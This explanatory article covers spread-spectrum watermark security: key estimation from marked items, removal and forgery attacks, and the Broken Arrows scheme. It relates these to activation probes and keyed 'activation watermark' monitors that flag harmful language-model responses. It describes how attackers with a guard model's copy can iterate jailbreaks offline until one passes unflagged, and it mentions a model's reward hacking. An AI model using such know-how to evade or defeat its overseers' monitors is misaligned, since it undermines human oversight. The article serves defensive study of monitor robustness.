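# Spread-spectrum watermarks under attackers who know the method, and what carries over to watermarks in language-model activations

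## Watermarks, monitors and the attacker who knows everything but the key

A digital watermark is a faint signal added to an image, a recording or other data so that a detector can find it later. Since the 1990s, engineers have developed watermarks to trace leaked copies of films, stop players from copying protected discs, and show where a picture came from. In spread-spectrum watermarking, the most studied family, the signal is a pseudo-random pattern determined by a secret key and spread over many pixels or sound samples. In 2026, researchers at the Mohamed bin Zayed University of Artificial Intelligence in Abu Dhabi applied a similar construction to the internal computations of a language model to flag harmful responses. By then, other researchers had spent about thirty years studying how the older watermarks fail.

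### Marks, detectors and their errors

A watermark changes the pixel values of a picture. An embedder might follow the secret pattern to make some pixels one or two brightness levels lighter (out of 256) and others slightly darker. This change stays in the picture through copying and format conversion, whereas a label in the file's metadata, such as a copyright line, is lost when someone takes a screenshot and when many websites convert an upload. The drawback is that the mark occupies the same pixels as the picture, which is far stronger than the mark and unrelated to it. Watermark researchers call the unmarked signal the *host* and the secret pattern the *carrier*.

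Many watermarking systems hide the secret signal in features extracted from the content rather than in raw pixels. *Watermarking Security Part One* (Cayre, Fontaine and Furon, 2005) describes a program that extracts a vector of features, usually with a standard mathematical transform, mixes the signal into that vector, then reverses the extraction to produce an ordinary-looking file. To detect the watermark, a program repeats the extraction and tests the vector for the signal. Spread-spectrum schemes test by correlation, a measure of how closely two lists of numbers rise and fall together.

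The test yields a score $T$, and the detector reports a mark when $T$ exceeds a threshold $\tau$. Hosts vary, so an unmarked picture will sometimes score above $\tau$ by chance, which is a *false positive*. A *miss* is a marked picture that scores at or below $\tau$. Raising $\tau$ reduces false positives but increases misses, and no threshold eliminates both unless the scores of marked and unmarked pictures never overlap.

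The same terms apply to a system that monitors a chatbot, where a false positive is an alarm about a harmless conversation and a miss is a harmful response that passes unflagged. If a service handles a million harmless conversations a day, a false-positive rate of 1% produces 10,000 false alarms a day, which can easily outnumber the correct ones. People who compare such systems therefore usually fix the false-positive rate first and then count the misses. The share of harmful responses that a system misses at that rate is its *evasion rate*.

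The errors discussed so far are accidental, but watermarks also face deliberate attacks, and the literature distinguishes two properties that matter against them. *Robustness* is survival under ordinary processing such as compression, added noise or cropping. For *security*, Cayre and colleagues adopt T. Kalker's definition, which requires that unauthorised people be unable to remove, read or write the hidden message. They concede that the two properties are closely related, since a pirate may compress a film precisely to degrade the watermark. They still class that as a matter of robustness, and reserve the word security for attacks that go beyond ordinary processing, especially those that exploit something the attacker has learned about the key. Two common aims of such attacks are *removal*, which changes a marked item so that the detector no longer fires while the item keeps its value,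 and *forgery*, which makes the detector fire on an item that the key holder never marked.

### Kerckhoffs's principle

In 1883 the linguist Auguste Kerckhoffs argued in a French military journal that a cipher should remain secure even if the enemy knows everything about how it works except the key. His assumption about what the enemy knows became standard in cryptography.

Watermarking adopted this principle late. According to Cayre and colleagues, the field had put nearly all its effort into robustness and had given security little attention. They offer two reasons for adopting Kerckhoffs's assumption. First, nobody can realistically expect to keep an algorithm secret for years. Second, a designer who relies on a secret method cannot state how much protection the secrecy gives, because that depends on leaks, disassembled devices and employees who disclose the method, so nobody should count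 on it. Designers may still keep their algorithms secret, but an expert who assesses a scheme should take the role of a pirate who already has the algorithm.

The secrecy of a key can be measured. Cayre and colleagues do this using the mathematician Claude Shannon's approach to ciphers. The embedder picks a key at random and marks many items with it. The attacker collects some of these items, each of which may reveal a little about the key. If they reveal nothing, the scheme is perfectly secure. Otherwise, its security level is the number of items an attacker needs to estimate the key accurately enough to use it. An analyst can often tell from the design alone whether that number is closer to a hundred or a million.

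A leaked key is also easier to replace than a leaked method, because the designer can generate a new key in a moment but has to invent a new method. Replacing the key helps less for media than for ciphers, because films already in circulation keep the old watermark.

The adversary in this picture, who knows the whole embedding and detection method and lacks only the key, is the *known-algorithm attacker*.

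### How providers watch a language model

A language model handles text as a sequence of *tokens*, which are words or pieces of words. The model consists of layers. For each token, every layer computes a list of numbers, often several thousand long, and passes it to the next layer. These lists are the model's *hidden states*, or *activations*. The last layer's output determines which token the model is likely to write next. Users see only the text, but the provider's machines compute the activations for every token of every conversation.

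A hidden state can be pictured as an arrow in a space with thousands of dimensions, where some directions correspond to recognisable content. *Models know when they’re reward hacking* (2026), from the interpretability company Goodfire, describes a direction that accompanies reward hacking, in which a model games its task instead of doing it. The researchers found this direction by subtracting the average hidden state on one set of examples from the average on a contrasting set, a method called "difference-in-means". When a new hidden state points in that direction, the model is probably reward hacking.

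Providers train models to decline harmful requests, but users get round the training with *jailbreaks*, prompts that get the model to answer anyway. A jailbreak may wrap the request in a role-play, encode it or translate it into another language, and programs can search automatically for wordings that work. Kramár, Engels and colleagues (2026) judge in *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini*, a Google DeepMind paper, that current training against harmful queries is not robust enough to stand alone. Providers therefore also need *monitors*, separate systems that flag harmful use of a deployed model. Some monitors interrupt the conversation, while others flag it without alerting the user so that the provider can review it later.

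One common design is the *guard model*, a second language model that classifies the prompt and response as safe or unsafe. Guard models can be precise, but they add expense and delay to every exchange. Kramár and colleagues estimate that a guard about as capable as the model it monitors could double the cost of the service.

The design that needs less compute is the *probe*, a small classifier that reads hidden states. *Investigating task-specific prompts and sparse autoencoders for activation monitoring* (Tillman and Mossing, OpenAI, 2025) describes the baseline recipe, which is to collect labelled examples, pick a layer, and fit a logistic regression to that layer's activations. The result is essentially one learned weight for each number in the hidden state. To score a response, the probe multiplies each number in a token's hidden state by its weight and adds up the products. A simple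 version then averages these sums over all tokens. Geometrically, the score measures how far the hidden states extend along a learned direction.

Cunningham, Peng and colleagues at Anthropic found in *Cost-Effective Constitutional Classifiers via Representation Re-use* that linear probes matched a separate classifier 2% of the size of the monitored model. The probes add almost no computation because the monitored model has already computed the hidden states they use.

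Kramár and colleagues at Google built probes to detect requests for help with cyberattacks, which is hard because attackers and defenders ask similar questions. When they set the threshold, they weighted a false alarm on ordinary traffic ten times as heavily as a missed attack. The probe they selected flagged 0.7% of ordinary short prompts and missed 8.58% of short attack prompts. Gemini 2.5 Flash, a language model prompted to do the same job, flagged 0.3% and missed the same 8.58%, at more than 10,000 times the cost. When another model rewrote the attacks as innocent-looking stories, the probe missed 42.46% and Gemini 2.5 Flash missed 20.65%. Combining the two gave a lower overall error than using either alone, though the error bars are wide. In the combined system, the probe decided the clear cases and passed the doubtful ones, about 8% of all cases, to the language model.

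Newer probes have narrowed the gap further and in some cases reversed it. Alfano, Stein and colleagues (2026), in *Monitoring Activations for Real-Time Detection of Cyber Misuse*, trained a probe with about 350,000 parameters on Beam, a large model from their company, Reflection AI. Unlike a simple linear probe, it keeps a memory of earlier tokens in the conversation. They set each monitor's threshold so that it flagged at most 5% of harmless validation sessions. On new sessions, the probe caught 93.1% of the harmful passages, while Kimi K3, a language model that read the text, caught 72.7%. The comparison favours the probe somewhat, because it was specialised for cyber misuse and Kimi K3 was not. The language models did better on short, isolated requests at low false-positive rates.

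### Hidden-state monitors in use

Probes are now used outside the laboratory, at least at the largest companies. Kramár and colleagues report that Google has deployed misuse probes in the versions of Gemini that the public uses. Anthropic also runs a cascade that begins with a probe, according to the research digest *AI safety at the frontier paper highlights of January 2026*. OpenAI uses probes on its internal traffic. Its *How we detect frontier model misalignment* (2026) lists them as "Layer 0", beneath a reviewing model, an investigative agent and finally human responders. That system looks for misbehaviour by the company's models rather than misuse by customers, but OpenAI researchers have built probes for misuse as well.

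Probes are still not standard, and Alfano and colleagues (November 2026) name three obstacles to wide adoption. First, probes on their own have been less accurate than language-model classifiers. Second, earlier researchers often gave a whole turn or conversation a single label, which makes it hard to know whether a probe can tell a harmful request from a harmless reply. Third, probes need to be integrated into the software that serves the model. This integration looks feasible, since their probe cut output by only 0.6% at 64 simultaneous users when it had a dedicated extra processor.

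All of these probes learn what to detect from labelled examples. None of the four companies describes its probes as using a secret key. This is weak evidence about what runs on their servers, since a provider with a silent monitor has little reason to disclose it.

### A monitor with a key

The lack of a secret key matters when the attacker knows everything else about the monitor, as Kerckhoffs assumed. *Adaptively Robust LLM Monitoring via Activation Watermarking*, the Abu Dhabi group's paper (Aremu, Ognev and colleagues, 2026), makes this argument. The most widely used guard models are free to download and deterministic, so the same text always gets the same verdict. An attacker can run a copy and try jailbreaks until one produces the harmful answer without the copy flagging it. Because the provider runs the same guard, that prompt will pass there too, and the provider will have seen none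 of the earlier attempts. Probes have a milder version of this weakness. Their directions come from the model itself, so anyone with the model's weights and some labelled examples can look for a similar direction. The risk is greatest for services built on openly released models. Someone attacking Gemini has neither the weights nor the probe, and has to rely on guesswork and a substitute model.

Published tests of probes mostly don't cover this attacker. When Alfano and colleagues replayed successful jailbreaks of Beam, their probe reduced the share of attacks that succeeded unflagged from 8.27% to 0.56%. But the attacking program had received no feedback from the probe, so the test measured only how many recorded attacks the probe would catch, not how well it would work against attackers who prepare for it. Kramár and colleagues judge that their own work does not significantly reduce the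 success of adaptive attacks.

Aremu and colleagues respond by giving the monitor a key. The provider uses the key to draw a random direction, then fine-tunes the model so that its hidden states align with that direction when a response breaks the rules and point away from it otherwise. The detector measures this alignment and compares it with a threshold. An ordinary probe finds a direction that the model already has, whereas this *activation watermark* adds one that nobody could find by examining the original model. Attackers may know the procedure and the base model, and may send the deployed model as many prompts as they like. But they can practise evading detection only against a *surrogate key*, which they draw themselves, and success against it need not carry over to the provider's key.

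Both the keyed direction and the correlation test come from media watermarking, where each has a record of failure. An attacker who gathers enough marked pictures can estimate the key. An attacker with *detector access*, the ability to submit items to the real detector and see its outputs, can work toward the key by trial and error. Some attacks remove a mark by jamming or misaligning it, without learning the key, and others copy a mark from one picture to another. Do these weaknesses carry over when the same direction and test are used on language-model activations?

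The answer is not obvious, because someone who attacks a film has a copy of the marked film, while a chatbot user receives only text. The hidden states that carry the mark stay on the provider's machines, and Aremu and colleagues assume that the detector's verdicts do too. But the chatbot user chooses the prompts and so influences the signal that the detector will read, which a film pirate could not do. We therefore need to check what each of the old attacks requires the attacker to know, hold or control.

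## How spread-spectrum marks are embedded and detected

### From radio to pictures

Spread spectrum began as a military radio technique. A transmitter that stays on one narrow frequency is easy to find and jam. A spread-spectrum transmitter uses far more bandwidth than its message needs and follows a pseudo-random code that it shares with the receiver. At any single frequency, its signal may be weaker than the background noise. A receiver that has the code and stays synchronized with it can add up the weak signals from the whole band to recover the message. A jammer without the code has to put noise on every frequency at once, which takes a lot of power.

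In 1997 Ingemar Cox, Joe Kilian, Tom Leighton and Talal Shamoon published the paper that made this idea a standard approach to watermarking. A related patent, *Secure spread spectrum watermarking for multimedia data*, treats the watermark as a narrow-band signal and the host picture or recording as the wideband channel it travels through. The host acts as the radio noise, because the detector has to find the mark underneath it. The patent puts the mark in the perceptually most significant components of the host, because compression discards details that viewers don't notice and would remove a mark hidden among them. Anyone who tries to wipe out the significant components also damages the picture.

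Cox and colleagues multiplied each chosen component by $1 + \alpha w_i$, where $w_i$ is a random number from the secret pattern, so strong components changed more than weak ones. They set $\alpha$ to 0.1, according to *Survey of Spread Spectrum Based Audio Watermarking Schemes*, which makes a typical change about a tenth of the component's value. To detect the mark, they subtracted the original picture from the suspect one and measured how closely the remainder resembled the pattern. Subtraction removes the host, but it requires the original, which a disc player that checks for copied films doesn't have. Many later schemes use a *blind* detector, which needs only the suspect item and the key.

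### Adding a pattern and finding it again

The simplest embedding rule is additive:

$$y = x + a\,w$$

Here $x$ is the host, a list of $n$ samples, and $w$ is the carrier, whose entries are $+1$ or $-1$ according to the key. The number $a$ sets the strength of the mark. A *linear correlation* detector multiplies each sample by the matching entry of the carrier and averages the products:

$$T = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} y_i w_i = a + \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} x_i w_i$$

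The mark contributes exactly $a$, because $w_i^2 = 1$. The other term is *host interference*, the picture's accidental resemblance to the carrier. Since the carrier's signs are random, the positive and negative products mostly cancel. If the host has mean 0 and standard deviation $\sigma$, the interference has mean 0 and standard deviation $\sigma/\sqrt{n}$. (A linear probe computes the same kind of sum on a hidden state, with learned weights where the watermark detector has secret signs.)

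For example, suppose a host has 10,000 samples with a standard deviation of 10, and the mark adds plus or minus 1 to each sample. The host varies too much for the mark to be detected from one sample, but the correlation averages over all of them. Its mean is 1 for marked items and 0 for unmarked ones, with a standard deviation of $10/\sqrt{10{,}000} = 0.1$ for both. A threshold of 0.475 is 4.75 standard deviations above the unmarked mean, so about one unmarked item in a million exceeds it. The threshold is also 5.25 standard deviations below the marked mean, so the detector misses fewer than one marked item in ten million. With only 100 samples, the standard deviation would be 1, as large as the mark's contribution to the correlation, and the test would be nearly useless.

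Suppose someone adds random noise with a standard deviation of 10, as strong as the host's variation and ten times as strong as the mark. The variances add, so the correlation's standard deviation rises to $\sqrt{200}/100 \approx 0.141$. The mean for marked items is still 1, because noise independent of the carrier averages out just as the host does. At the old threshold, the detector now misses about one marked item in 10,000.

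False alarms also increase, to about four in 10,000 among unmarked items with the same noise. Getting back to one in a million requires raising the threshold to about 0.672, and the detector then misses about 1% of marked items. The problem can also occur without an attack. A busy, high-contrast picture with a standard deviation of 20 sets off a false alarm nearly 1% of the time at the original threshold. A single threshold for the linear correlation therefore can't guarantee the same false-positive rate for all pictures.

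### The cone around the secret direction

Dividing by the lengths of the two vectors solves this problem. *Normalised correlation*, also known as cosine similarity, is

$$c(y,w) = \frac{y \cdot w}{\lVert y\rVert\,\lVert w\rVert} = \cos\theta$$

where $\theta$ is the angle between the item and the carrier. Someone who reduces a picture's contrast to 40% also reduces the example's mean linear correlation from 1 to 0.4, below the threshold, and most marks go undetected. The angle stays the same. With linear correlation, the vectors that trigger the detector fill everything on one side of a flat boundary. With normalised correlation, they fill a cone whose tip is at the origin and whose axis is the carrier.

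Many schemes ignore the sign of the correlation, which adds a second cone around $-w$. Comesaña, Merhav and Barni, in *Asymptotically Optimum Universal One-Bit Watermarking for Gaussian Covertexts and Gaussian Attacks* (2008), derive this double cone as the best detection region for very long hosts when host and noise both follow a normal distribution. An unmarked Gaussian host with independent samples of equal variance has no preferred direction, so the false-positive rate is simply the share of all directions that the double cone covers:

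$$P_{\text{FA}} = 1 - I_{\cos^2\theta}\!\left(\tfrac{1}{2}, \tfrac{n-1}{2}\right)$$

Here $\theta$ is the cone's half-angle and $I$ is the regularised incomplete beta function, which standard software can evaluate. The rate falls roughly like $(\sin\theta)^n$ as the number of dimensions $n$ grows.

In high dimensions, nearly all directions are nearly perpendicular to any given one. In the 10,000-sample example, the cosine for unmarked items has a standard deviation of only 0.01. A threshold of 0.0475 gives a cone with a half-angle of about 87.3 degrees. This is almost as wide as a half-space, but only about one random direction in a million falls inside it. Including the second cone would double that. A typical marked item is also nearly perpendicular to the carrier, at 84.3 degrees, which puts it only three degrees inside the cone. Adding the same noise as before lowers the marked item's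 cosine from about 0.10 to 0.07. The normalised detector then misses about 1% of marked items and keeps false alarms at one in a million, without the new threshold that the linear detector needed.

Real pictures do have preferred directions, so the formula needs another justification in practice. *Watermarking across Modalities for Content Tracing and Generative AI* (2025), a thesis that applies the double cone to features from a neural network, justifies it by having the key holder draw the key's direction uniformly at random, which makes the formula hold for any fixed picture. But the guarantee then holds only on average over keys. A key that happens to lie near a direction many pictures share will cause more false alarms than the formula predicts.

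### Cancelling the host's interference

Additive embedding makes no use of something the embedder knows, which is the host. Before marking a picture, the embedder can compute its accidental correlation with the carrier, $h = \frac{1}{n}\sum x_i w_i$, and compensate for it. Malvar and Florencio (2003), in *Improved Spread Spectrum*, introduced a scheme that does this. For a mark that only has to be present or absent, their rule becomes

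$$y = x + (a - \lambda h)\,w, \qquad T = a + (1-\lambda)h$$

where $\lambda$ sets how much of the interference to cancel. At $\lambda = 0$ this is ordinary additive embedding, and at $\lambda = 1$ the host drops out of the marked item's score altogether.

In the example, cancelling the interference uses only about 1% of the mark's power, because the interference is typically about 0.1. The embedder can keep the average distortion unchanged by reducing $a$ from 1 to 0.995. Without noise, every marked item then scores exactly 0.995. With noise of standard deviation 10 and the threshold at 0.672, cancellation reduces the share of marked items that the detector misses from about 1% to 0.06%.

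The false-alarm rate doesn't improve, because the embedder doesn't alter unmarked pictures. The benefit is larger when the watermark carries a message, because the embedder has then processed every item the detector reads. Malvar and Florencio encode each bit in the sign of the correlation, and in some of their examples the error probability fell by ten or more orders of magnitude.

Cancellation also has drawbacks. *Watermark Embedding and Detection* (2007), a thesis on combining cancellation with better detectors, notes that improved spread spectrum does not account for how the host's values are distributed. Schemes of this kind also do not account for where viewers will notice a change, which the thesis gives as a reason not to use them in practice.

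### Robustness and security

The noise calculation measures robustness, assuming that whoever adds the noise knows nothing about the carrier. Kalker thought of a robust watermark as a communication channel inside the content, with a capacity that declines smoothly as the content degrades. He defined security, in terms the field adopted, as keeping unauthorised users out of that channel.

Cayre and colleagues list three known strategies for defeating robustness: removing enough of the mark's energy, jamming the hidden channel, and desynchronising the content. In the example, compression that halves the mark without changing the host lowers the mean correlation to 0.5, barely above the original threshold of 0.475, so the detector misses about 40% of marked items. Jamming corresponds to the added noise, which widens the spread of the correlations without changing their mean.

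Desynchronisation misaligns the mark with the detector's copy of the carrier without weakening the mark. If someone deletes the first sample of a recording, the detector multiplies every later sample by the wrong entry of the carrier, the products cancel, and the correlation falls to about 0. Cropping or slightly rotating a picture has the same effect. The detector can try many alignments, but each one adds a chance of a false alarm. Trying a thousand alignments could raise the false-alarm rate from one in a million to as much as one in a thousand.

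An attacker who has the carrier can simply subtract some of it. Against the normalised detector, subtracting slightly more than half the carrier brings a typical marked item below the threshold, with a change of about 0.53 per sample. An attacker without the carrier who adds random noise needs a standard deviation of about 18.5 to bring half of the marked items below the threshold. That is 35 times as large and would visibly spoil a photograph. An attacker therefore has good reason to look for the key, and it may still be possible to find the key of a scheme that survives heavy noise. In *Past and Future of Digital Watermarking*, Kalker (2008) described watermarking as a well-understood technique for hidden communication, but thought the poor understanding of its security was one of the main reasons it had done so little for copyright protection.

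### Broken Arrows

Furon and Bas designed *Broken Arrows* (2008) with both properties in mind. It is an image watermark for the second BOWS contest, in which the public tried to remove marks from pictures. The scheme is *zero-bit*, meaning that the detector reports only whether a mark is present.

The embedder first applies a wavelet transform, which turns the picture into coefficients that describe detail at different scales and places. In the contest settings given by Bas and Furon in *Key Length Estimation of Zero-Bit Watermarking Schemes* (2012), a picture of 512 by 512 pixels yields 258,048 coefficients. The embedder correlates these with 256 secret carriers, which reduces the picture to a vector of 256 numbers. This produces the spread-spectrum gain, because a host unrelated to the carriers keeps only about a thousandth of its energy in the reduced vector, while the embedder puts the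 mark in those 256 directions.

The key defines 30 double cones with perpendicular axes in the 256-dimensional space. The embedder moves the host into the nearest cone, so different pictures end up in different cones. Furon and Bas wanted this diversity for security, but contestants later estimated the secret directions from large collections of marked pictures. An unmarked picture can also fall into any of the 30 cones by accident, so the false-positive rate can be up to 30 times that of one cone.

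Where the embedder should stop inside the cone depends on the expected attack. Comesaña and colleagues push the host through the boundary by the shortest route and then move it parallel to the axis, which gives the best protection against random noise. Furon and Bas expected an attacker to head for the nearest point on the boundary, so they maximised the distance to that point. Their embedder moves the host at right angles to the boundary until it reaches the axis or uses up the permitted distortion. If the host reaches the axis first, the embedder then moves it along the axis. For the same distortion, marked pictures end up closer to the axis than under Comesaña and colleagues' rule.

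Finally, the embedder converts the change back into wavelet coefficients, altering large coefficients more than small ones, as Cox and colleagues did. The change was limited to a *peak signal-to-noise ratio* (PSNR) of 43 decibels. PSNR compares the size of a change with the full brightness range, and higher values mean smaller changes. At 43 decibels, the typical change is about 1.8 brightness levels out of 256. In *Broken Arrows*, Furon and Bas tested the scheme on 2,000 images with a false-positive rate below three in a million. They processed the images in ways that included denoising, two kinds of compression and rescaling, and judged the overall robustness promising.

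*Towards transformation-resilient provenance detection of digital media* (2020) notes that the scheme has no defence against rotation and cropping. It still treats the scheme as the state of the art for zero-bit image watermarks, twelve years after the scheme was published.

### Broken Arrows against neural watermarks

By then most new image watermarks came from neural networks. One network embeds a message of a hundred or more bits and another decodes it, and developers train the two together on compressed, blurred or otherwise processed images. Gesny and Giboulot (2026), in *Do Modern Post-Hoc Watermarking Methods Beat Broken-Arrows?*, suspected that this approach had weakened security. Neural detectors are vulnerable to *adversarial examples*, inputs with tiny calculated changes that change a network's output. These detectors also lack a key, so anyone who obtains a detector can remove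 or copy its marks.

Gesny and Giboulot, of the French institute Inria, compared Broken Arrows with two neural systems, TrustMark and Videoseal. A neural decoder for a 256-bit message computes 256 numbers and rounds each to 0 or 1. Gesny and Giboulot skipped the rounding, wrote the expected message as a vector of plus and minus ones, and measured the angle between that vector and the decoder's output. They also rescaled the outputs so that unmarked pictures had no preferred direction, as the false-positive formula requires. All three detectors then used cones: one cone in 256 dimensions for Videoseal, one in 100 dimensions for TrustMark, and 50 in 128 dimensions for this version of Broken Arrows.

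They marked 200 photographs of 1,024 by 1,024 pixels at 42 decibels, which typically changes a pixel by two brightness levels. They set the false-positive rate at one in a million. Then they tried to remove the marks under four assumptions about the attacker's knowledge and measured how much each successful attack changed the marked picture.

In the *white-box* test, the attacker has the whole detector. For the neural detectors, a program computed which small changes would lower their scores fastest. It removed the marks at around 60 decibels, a change of about a quarter of a brightness level, which is near the limit of what an ordinary image file can store. For Broken Arrows, Gesny and Giboulot also disclosed the secret key, which they admit is unfair to that scheme, and calculated the best possible attack from a formula. This attack removed every mark only at around 40 decibels, a change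 ten times as large and slightly larger than the watermark itself. They explain the difference by "blind spots" in the neural detectors, which learned their detection regions from a finite set of pictures. Broken Arrows has no such blind spots because its detection region is a cone defined by a formula.

In the *black-box* test, the attacker sees only the detector's yes-or-no answers and may submit 2,000 images. Removing every Broken Arrows mark required nearly 15 decibels more distortion than removing every neural one, which means changing the image more than five times as much. This surprised Gesny and Giboulot, because the attack program works best on detectors with nearly flat boundaries, such as Broken Arrows. They found that the program's first successful images were much more distorted for Broken Arrows than for Videoseal, and that it improved slowly from there. A longer attack might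 therefore narrow the gap.

The results were closer when the attacker had no access to the detector. In the *oracle* test, a substitute measure guides the attack. One program, WmForger, uses a neural network's image ratings to guide its attack. It worked well on TrustMark, less well on Videoseal and not at all on Broken Arrows. Another shrinks the picture, passes it through a network that compresses and rebuilds images, and pastes in rebuilt patches. This did more damage to Broken Arrows, because shrinking and rebuilding remove the middle-frequency detail that holds much of its mark. Broken Arrows was the most secure of the three against attacks that kept the PSNR at 35 decibels or higher, but Videoseal held up better when the attacker accepted more distortion.

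In the *blind* test, the attacker gets no feedback, so the test measures robustness in the classical sense. Erasing the marks from all three systems required distorting the image to 30 decibels or worse, a change of at least about eight brightness levels. Among ordinary processing steps that leave the geometry unchanged, only very heavy JPEG compression had an effect, and it defeated TrustMark but not the other two. Videoseal was slightly more robust than the others.

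For a detector that only checks whether a mark is present, these results favour the older design on security, with little loss of robustness. But the comparison omits rotation, cropping and changes of perspective, against which Broken Arrows is known to be weak and modern systems usually have some protection. Broken Arrows was also built for presence detection, whereas the neural systems carry long messages, which the test did not take into account. Gesny and Giboulot also drew a new key for every image, so no attacker in their tests could compare several images marked with the same key.

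## How marked examples reveal the key

An attacker who collects several pictures marked with the same key can average them. The pictures' content differs and tends to cancel, while the carrier is the same in every picture and keeps its full strength. With enough pictures, the attacker gets a recognisable copy of this secret pattern without using the detector.

In the earlier example, hosts of 10,000 samples have a standard deviation $\sigma$ of 10 and the mark has strength $a = 1$. In the average of $N$ marked items, the host part has a standard deviation of $10/\sqrt{N}$, while the carrier's entries are still plus and minus one. The cosine between the average $\hat w$ and the true carrier $w$ is about

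$$\cos(\hat w, w) = \frac{1}{\sqrt{1 + \sigma^2/(N a^2)}}$$

A single marked item has a cosine of 0.10 with the carrier. The average of 100 items has a cosine of 0.71, and the average of 900 has a cosine of 0.95. These figures assume all the items carry the same known message. If a message bit sometimes flips the carrier's sign, an attacker who knows the messages can flip those items back before averaging.

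### The security level

Cayre and colleagues built a general theory of this kind of leak. They measure the leak with *Fisher information*, which is large when a small change in the carrier would noticeably change the probability of what the attacker sees. The Cramér–Rao bound uses Fisher information to set a lower limit on the mean squared error of any unbiased estimate of the carrier. Fisher information from independent items adds, so doubling the number of items halves this limit. With Gaussian hosts and known messages, simple averaging reaches the limit.

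Their security level for additive spread spectrum is

$$N^\star = \frac{N_c\,\sigma^2}{\gamma^2}$$

where $N_c$ is the number of carriers, usually one per message bit, and $\gamma$ is the strength of the whole mark. The papers scale these quantities differently. Cayre and colleagues give each carrier a total length of 1, but the power ratio they state, $\gamma^2/\sigma^2$, fits carriers with an average power of 1 per sample. The plus and minus ones in the example have that power, so $\gamma$ is the same as $a$ and the security level is $10^2/1^2 = 100$ items. At that point, the error in the estimate is as strong as the carrier itself, which is why the cosine is 0.71.

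Adding carriers raises the security level because they have to share the permitted distortion. A mark of the same total strength with 30 carriers has a level of 3,000. The length of the host doesn't appear in the formula, since the attacker estimates each entry of the carrier separately, but a longer host raises the level indirectly by allowing a weaker mark. A detector that reads a million samples is just as reliable with a mark a tenth as strong, and that weaker mark raises the level for one carrier from 100 to 10,000.

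### Perfect covering

Could a watermark leak nothing at all? Shannon called a cipher perfectly secret if an intercepted message leaves the odds on every possible original text unchanged. Cayre and colleagues adapt this definition to watermarks. An embedding method achieves *perfect covering* if seeing a marked item $y$ leaves the odds on every possible watermark signal $w$ unchanged:

$$p(w \mid y) = p(w)$$

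The host has to hide the watermark signal, as the key hides the text in a cipher, so perfect covering requires a host at least as unpredictable as the signal. Perfect covering also protects the key against someone who sees only marked items, because the key affects those items only through the signal.

Additive spread spectrum doesn't achieve this. Marked items scatter around the watermark signal instead of around zero, so observing an item makes the signals that correlate with it more probable. In the example, one item with a known message gives the attacker about 72 bits of information on a carrier with 10,000 random signs. That is far too little to reconstruct the carrier, but the next item adds nearly as much.

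Software usually generates the carriers from a short random number called a seed. Three marked items contain enough information to identify a 128-bit seed in principle, but the obvious way to find it is to try $2^{128}$ seeds. Cayre and colleagues therefore treat the carriers themselves as the key, since a pirate who has estimated them doesn't need the seed.

Perfect covering is possible in other schemes, but it protects against only some attackers. In *substitutive* watermarking, the host is a string of bits, the key is a secret list of positions, and the embedder writes the message over the bits at those positions. If the host and the message are both random, the marked string is random and reveals nothing about the positions. But an attacker who also knows the messages can rule out any position where the bit disagrees with the message. Each marked string eliminates about half of the wrong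 candidates, so about nine are enough to find 64 secret positions among 512. If the embedder writes the same message every time, the attacker can look for bits that never change.

### Messages, originals or neither

Cayre and colleagues therefore calculate security levels separately for three kinds of attacker.

In a *known-message attack*, the attacker has marked items and knows the message in each one. The message may be easy to guess, such as an author's name or a film's copying status. To estimate one carrier, the attacker multiplies each item by the sign its message gives that carrier, then averages the results. That carrier adds up, while the hosts and the other carriers cancel. The security level is the $N^\star$ above, and the attacker learns every carrier with its correct sign and place in the message, which is enough to read, erase and write messages. This result applies to plain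 additive embedding. When the embedder adjusts the mark to the host, as in improved spread spectrum, the attacker can no longer work out from the message exactly how much of each carrier an item contains.

In a *watermarked-only attack*, the attacker has only the marked items. Plain averaging now fails because random message bits flip the carriers, making them cancel too. But the flips increase the variation along the carriers. In the one-carrier example, a marked item's coordinate along the carrier is either +100 or −100, plus host variation with a standard deviation of 10. Every perpendicular direction has only the host variation. *Principal component analysis* (PCA), a standard method for finding the directions in which a collection varies most, should recover the carrier from 100 items with a cosine of about 0.70, compared with 0.71 when the messages are known.

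Cayre and colleagues were surprised to get the same security level for both attacks, though they had to approximate the result for several carriers. The attacks differ in what the attacker can do afterwards. An attacker who doesn't know the messages can't determine a carrier's sign, because reversing the carrier and all the bits it encodes produces exactly the same marked items. With several carriers, the attacker also can't tell which one encodes which bit. Despite this *signed permutation* ambiguity, the attacker can erase messages and see when two items carry the same one, but can't read a message or write a chosen one. A few items with known messages can resolve the ambiguity. If the detector only checks whether a watermark is present and ignores the sign of the correlation, a reversed carrier works just as well as the true one.

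When several carriers are equally strong, the attacker needs a second step, because PCA finds only the *subspace* they span, meaning all the directions their combinations can produce. Message bits are plus or minus one, so within that subspace the marked items cluster around the corners of a cube whose edges are parallel to the carriers. *Independent component analysis*, a method developed to separate mixed signals such as several voices in one recording, can find those edges. Cayre, Fontaine and Furon (2005), in *Watermarking security part two*, used it to recover secret carriers and tested the theoretical security levels by simulation. Their companion paper distinguishes the number of items an attack needs from the computing power it needs, as Shannon did for ciphers.

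In a *known-original attack*, the attacker has both the marked and unmarked versions of each item. These pairs are useful to a pirate because they can reveal a key that also protects films available only in marked form. Cayre and colleagues give the example of old films, which studios first released without protection. Subtracting the original removes all host interference. If there is one carrier, a single pair reveals everything about it except its sign. If there are $N_c$ carriers, $N_c$ pairs with sufficiently different messages reveal the subspace they span. Separating the carriers takes more pairs. One algorithm that Cayre and colleagues cite needs more than $N_c^2$, or over 900 for 30 carriers, and the attacker still doesn't learn the carriers' signs or order.

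### Real pictures

These calculations assume Gaussian hosts with independent samples. Doerr and Dugelay, in *Danger of Low-Dimensional Watermarking Subspaces*, tested the idea on 500 real images of 512 by 512 pixels. They marked the images with several additive schemes, changing a typical pixel by about three brightness levels. The attacker had no originals, so they estimated each watermark by subtracting a blurred copy of the marked image, which left the fine detail where watermarks usually lie. The attacker discarded estimates above eight brightness levels, which mostly came from sharp edges, and used PCA to find the subspace shared by the rest. They could then remove a mark without knowing the individual carriers, by deleting the part of the image that lay in this subspace.

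More images gave better estimates, and more carriers made the subspace harder to find. With 60 carriers, the attack still removed at least 63% of the watermark's energy. Doerr and Dugelay expected this to defeat most detectors, although they measured the remaining energy and didn't report detection rates. Adapting the watermark to what viewers notice weakened the attack only slightly.

An attacker can get hundreds of items marked with the same key from a single film, because many video schemes mark each frame like a still picture. Doerr and Dugelay calculate that taking one frame every ten seconds from a 90-minute film gives 540 marked pictures.

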